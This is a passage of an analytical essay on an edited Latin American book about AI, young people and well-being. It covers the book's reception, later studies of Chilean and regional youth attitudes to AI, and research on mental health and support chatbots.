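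The opportunity in Bron's chapter is that viewers find things they enjoy, which could include an Argentine film that no cinema in their town would show. This doesn't necessarily improve their well-being. Camila's score doesn't reflect that it is one in the morning and she has an exam. Netflix wants to keep its subscribers, and a recommendation can help it do that even if a teenager loses two hours of sleep.

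Under Brazil's new law, services that show licensed films and series do not have to offer a switch for personalised recommendations if they provide age ratings, parental controls and a channel for complaints. Netflix probably qualifies for this exemption. But it must still prevent compulsive use, so it could get into trouble for starting episodes automatically.

### Instagram Stories and a voice assistant for the arts

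Castro, also from Argentina, writes about Instagram Stories, short posts that can combine pictures, video, text and music and disappear after 24 hours. Young people use them to express their identity and build social lives. Castro argues that this way of using the web creates "new subjects, new subjectivities" among the people who live with and produce digital stories.

This view of the platform is more generous than the one in the Chilean chapter on Instagram's interface, perhaps partly because of the format. Stories in 2019 had no public count of likes and disappeared from view after a day, so a girl might use one to show her friends a tearful face or a bad haircut that she would not put among her permanent pictures. The company and anyone who takes a screenshot can keep the picture for longer, so sharing it freely still requires some trust.

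The claim about new kinds of people is harder to assess. Teenagers tried out identities in diaries and on bedroom walls long before Instagram, and Palenzuela Fundora mentions no interviews or comparison that would show what Stories changed. Castro's description of what young people do with the format is believable without the larger theory. It supports the idea that Stories give young people a chance to express themselves, but it doesn't show that users feel better or less alone.

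The Colombian chapter describes the research, design and production of a voice assistant for the arts, which uses AI to recreate the stories and work of important cultural figures for young people. The chapter presents it as a way for the public to make cultural archives their own. Most archives are hard for teenagers to use because you need to know what to ask for before you can find it. With a voice assistant, a pupil could ask who a painter was, hear a short answer and ask another question. It could also help people who read with difficulty or cannot see the screen.

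Here, at least, a team built the assistant, which shows that the idea was practical. Palenzuela Fundora gives no figures for how many young people used it, whether they came back, or what they learned. A useful test would be to give the assistant to some school classes and an ordinary online archive to others, then compare how much the pupils explored and what they remembered a month later. A version built today would probably use a language model, which could answer many more questions but might also make up quotations from a poet, so the test would also need to check whether its answers were accurate.

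## How was the book received, and what did later research with young people find?

The book seems to have had one published review, by Palenzuela Fundora, in December 2020. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had closed schools across the region, and young people with an internet connection were spending more time on platforms. Palenzuela Fundora argues that this increased their exposure to AI and made the book more relevant. She calls it an essential reference on its subject and says its greatest contribution is to bring together five large themes, a wide variety of theories and methods, and prominent authors from the region.

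Palenzuela Fundora, who reviewed the book, earned her doctorate at the University of Chile, where Brossi teaches, and the journal that carried her review belongs to the university's sociology department. Brossi works in another faculty, and Palenzuela Fundora criticises the book freely, so these connections are no reason to dismiss her judgement, though they do make a second opinion desirable. No other review appears to exist, and the editors do not seem to have replied to hers in print.

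### Three criticisms

Besides objecting to the all-Brazilian fourth part, Palenzuela Fundora makes three main criticisms, which she offers as improvements for a future edition. One is that the book should discuss what "youths", "children" and "adolescents" mean as thoroughly as it discusses AI. Some chapters, she writes, use "young people" as a label for whoever they study or want to reach. Others define young people by age range or stage of development, and then explain what they do online as typical of their age. She thinks this sometimes hides their skills and the content they produce. For instance, a researcher who explains a 16-year-old's video editing as a phase may overlook the skill the teenager has learned.

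Her summary of the chapters partly supports her. Several are mainly about children or adolescents, although the book's title refers only to youths. A six-year-old with a talking doll and a 22-year-old looking for work need different things from a law or a school, which is easy to forget when one word covers both. But Castro's chapter describes young Instagram users as producers of digital stories, so at least one author gave them the active role that she finds missing elsewhere.

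Her second criticism is that the book leaves "well-being" underdeveloped. In several chapters the term covers inclusion and freedom from discrimination, but she wants much more. This is her strongest point, because the word is in the title of both the book and its fourth part, where the subjects she lists are democracy, disinformation, automated government and toys. Inclusion and well-being can also conflict. A girl who gets her first smartphone can join the class chat and look up her homework, but she may sleep worse, and without a definition of well-being nobody can say whether the phone has made her better off.

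Finally, Palenzuela Fundora wanted the book to state its political position more openly, including which knowledge and practices it helps to legitimise and which it helps to subvert. She also wanted it to put more pressure on the multinationals that own most AI algorithms, on the region's governments and on specific institutions. Her criticism is only partly convincing, because the book does take political positions. Brossi and Dodds object to a few companies controlling the infrastructure, Rocha and Guío want binding rules, and contributors to the fourth part ask the makers of AI systems to take more responsibility for privacy. But the book seems to have few specific targets. Palenzuela Fundora mentions no passage in which an author accuses a named company of a specific harm or tells a named ministry what to change, and she describes Bron's chapter on Netflix as being about how the company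 improves its recommendations.

### Who has used the book

At least two later articles cite the book. In one of them, *Chilean Youth's Perspectives Towards AI and Robots*, Brossi, Castillo Hinojosa and Takahashi (2023) cite it once, with two other works, to support the idea that young people's participation can help stop AI from worsening exclusion.

The other article, *Imaginarios adolescentes y juveniles sobre la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (Mateus, Leon and Paucar, 2025), makes more use of the book. It reviews research on how young people in the region imagine AI, and draws repeatedly on a chapter by Ricaurte Quijano about adolescents in Mexico. They give its pages as 51 to 59, which fall between Sánchez's definition of AI on page 21 and Brossi and Dodds's argument about infrastructure on page 64, so it is almost certainly the Mexican chapter in the book's first part.

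According to Mateus and colleagues' summary of the chapter, Ricaurte Quijano found that the adolescents tended to attribute feelings and even "life" to AI, partly because of voice assistants and the robots they had seen in the media. The adolescents also imagined futures in which robots surpass people or take their jobs. This slightly weakens the criticism about "youth", since at least one chapter dealt with what young people themselves think.

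However, Mateus and colleagues cite the book incorrectly. They give the editors as J. Dodds and V. Brossi, leave out Passeron, shorten the title, and name the transmedia chair as the publisher instead of LOM. A student who searched a library catalogue with these details might not find the book, and citation-counting software might miss the citation.

There is no sign that a government has used the book in a law or an AI strategy, but Brossi has advised on policy directly. The author's note to the 2023 article lists membership of an expert mission on AI for Colombia and consulting for international bodies including UNESCO and UNICEF. Ideas from the book may have reached officials through this work without being cited.

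### Students as designers

In a later chapter, *Student-centred requirements for the ethics of AI in education* (2022), Brossi, Castillo and Cortesi build on the Beijing Consensus, a 2019 statement on AI and education from a UNESCO conference. They argue that students should have a voice in designing, developing, introducing and regulating AI for education. They warn that adults who consider only their own point of view may exclude young people from decisions that are important for young people's future. The chapter also recommends research methods based on experience working with students in Latin America.

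A school might, for example, buy software that flags pupils who are likely to drop out. Before switching it on, the school could ask pupils which records the software should use. They might explain that half the class is late on Mondays because the early bus doesn't run. Programmers wouldn't know this, and the software would otherwise treat the lateness as a loss of interest. But pupils have little power. A 13-year-old cannot check a statistical model or cancel a contract, so the school can easily consult pupils and then ignore what they said.

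The chapter comes close to two things Palenzuela Fundora asked for. It calls for recognition of young people's "multiple identities and voices", and it brings them into regulation, which is a political matter. ANID's profile of Brossi also lists, without a date, a research project on digital citizenship and adolescent well-being in multicultural education, which may have begun before Palenzuela Fundora's review. The 2023 article doesn't cite the review either, and the overlap may be a coincidence.

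### Thirty Chileans on AI and robots

For the 2023 study, the researchers gave 30 young people a structured questionnaire, some online and some in person, and sorted the answers into themes. Fifteen participants were male, 14 were female and one was non-binary. Their families' incomes ranged from low to upper-middle, and all 30 lived in cities. The questionnaire came from GenZAI, a project directed by Takahashi that began by comparing the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan and later added Chile and four other countries.

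Most of the 30 participants were enthusiastic about AI, although most knew little about it. They tended to think of a robot as a machine with a body and of AI as software. One 13-year-old had learned about AI mainly from *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, an animated film in which robots round up the human race. This fits the claim in the book's first part that people get many of their ideas about AI from films.

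The participants wanted machines to help people, not replace them. Many would let a robot mark tests because it would apply the same standard to everyone, but they wanted humans to decide university admissions because a person can consider more than grades. They thought robots could help old people wash and dress. A 14-year-old girl worried that a robot companion might draw old people away from human relationships. Others feared that robots would take jobs. Some wanted the makers of self-driving cars to be held responsible for accidents.

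Participants often mentioned the environment. They hoped for electric cars, machines that clean the air and inventions that end droughts. According to the abstract, they were strongly concerned about how AI and robots may affect the environment, but the answers in the article mostly express hope that technology will repair the damage. No participant quoted in the article mentions the electricity and water that data centres use, now a common complaint about AI.

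The study has some problems with its data. The abstract gives the participants' ages as 12 to 23, the method section gives 12 to 17, and the article quotes people of 21 and 23. One quotation attributed to a 12-year-old boy refers to "when I was in school", so that age may be wrong too. Brossi and colleagues used ChatGPT to improve the transcriptions and translations. They write that this did not alter the meaning, but some of the children's quotations read like corporate writing, and it is hard to tell how they really spoke.

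The sample is also too small to show how common an opinion is. The article gives phrases such as "the majority" without numbers, so suppose that 20 of the 30, or 67%, were enthusiastic. If the researchers had picked the 30 at random from all young Chileans, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.17

If the participants had been picked at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 84%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the researchers chose people for variety and included nobody from the countryside. Interviews like these are better at showing what kinds of hopes and fears exist than how common they are.

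Brossi and colleagues accept most of this. They call the sample small, and write that youth is not homogeneous and that future research should consider age, gender, income and place. Palenzuela Fundora makes much the same point about "youth". But the 2023 study reports the 12-year-olds and the 23-year-olds together and does not compare richer participants with poorer ones.

### Other young people in the region

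Mateus and colleagues meant to review research on adolescents, but they found so few other studies from Latin America that they widened the age range to 10 to 24. Even then, only ten of their 19 sources came from the region. They warn that the findings do not apply to the region as a whole.

The mixture of hope and fear among the 30 Chileans also appears in *Young People and Social Representations on Artificial Intelligence in Peru and Colombia* (Vite-León, Poggi-Parodi and Lopera-Moreno, 2024), which studied what young people associate with AI. Mateus and colleagues report that these young people connected it with algorithms, data collection and the imitation of human abilities. Some described the future in terms of science fiction, either cyberpunk, with its dark cities and powerful corporations, or solarpunk, in which technology and nature coexist. They also worried about jobs, privacy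 and the environment.

Students in Mexico, Argentina, Peru and Ecuador told another group of researchers that politicians and the media debate AI without listening to them. This supports the argument Brossi made in a 2022 chapter for student participation. Access also still varies greatly. In a UNICEF consultation, some adolescents in Manaus, a Brazilian city in the Amazon, had never heard of AI. UNICEF published those results in 2021, before ChatGPT, so fewer adolescents there would probably be unaware of AI now.

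Larger samples have begun to appear. In *Mexican youth on AI* (2026), Gutiérrez Gutiérrez, Mendoza Zaragoza and Herrera Corona surveyed 560 pupils aged 11 to 15 online about how well they knew AI, how often they used it and what they expected from it in education. A random sample of 560 would reduce the margin of error in the example above from 17 percentage points to four. But these pupils all attended technical junior high schools, so the results may not hold for other Mexican teenagers, and are even less likely to hold for the 19-year-olds whom the 2019 book also counts as young.

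### Mental health online

Research on mental health is most relevant to the criticism about well-being. The Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB) works for the governments of Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. Its *El impacto de la digitalización en la salud mental y el bienestar*, released in March 2026, treats young people's mental health as a test of how well governments manage digital technology.

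The young people in the study valued the internet for friendship, learning, creativity and activism. They also described pressure to be seen, constant comparison with others, online violence and difficulty disconnecting. Researchers could measure these in a study of well-being, for example by asking teenagers how they slept and how often they felt worse after looking at other people's pictures. SEGIB notes that the region has little comparable data of this kind.

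Many participants knew that algorithms choose what they see, but they had few ways to do anything about it. They wanted more responsibility from platforms, clear state regulation, better digital education and safe places to report abuse. This is close to the argument about privacy in the book's fourth part. It also gives some support to Palenzuela Fundora's wish for more pressure on companies and governments. SEGIB gives no number of participants in its account of their views, so it is unclear how widely those views are held.

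SEGIB also discusses chatbots that offer emotional support. They can help where psychologists are scarce, but they may misjudge who is in danger, and they collect very private information. There is little evidence from the region. Mateus and colleagues describe adolescents who like having a mental health chatbot available at any hour, but they rely on a study of young people in the far north, where health services and schools differ a good deal from those in rural Bolivia.

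*Uso de sistemas chatbots para la detección y prevención del suicidio* (2026), an undergraduate journalism thesis at the University of Chile supervised by Brossi, is about young people's interaction with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It examines what users type for patterns that indicate suicidal thoughts, and whether the chatbots could play a complementary role in supporting young people and preventing crises. The abstract states these aims but gives no results. Because the thesis is student work in journalism, it is not a sound basis for deciding whether a chatbot is safe for someone at risk.

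An earlier thesis under Brossi's supervision, *#vamosjuntxs* (2022), produced short videos and graphics for social media about warning signs and how to support a friend. Everyone who saw a video got the same advice, which people could check before publication. A chatbot instead writes a new answer for each person, often at night and with nobody else watching. Some mental health chatbots existed in 2019, but they mostly followed scripts, so the book could not have covered general-purpose systems in which millions of people confide.

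Detecting risk from messages is difficult even for a good system. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 young users are at serious risk, and that the software flags 90% of them but also 5% of the others. It will flag 90 people correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 15% of its warnings will be right, and it will miss ten people who need help. If each warning led to a call to the user's parents or the police, hundreds of teenagers would needlessly get a frightening visit, and some would stop confiding in anyone. A gentler response, such as asking how the person is and offering the number of a helpline with trained staff, does less harm when the software is wrong. SEGIB recommends that digital support of this kind include human help.
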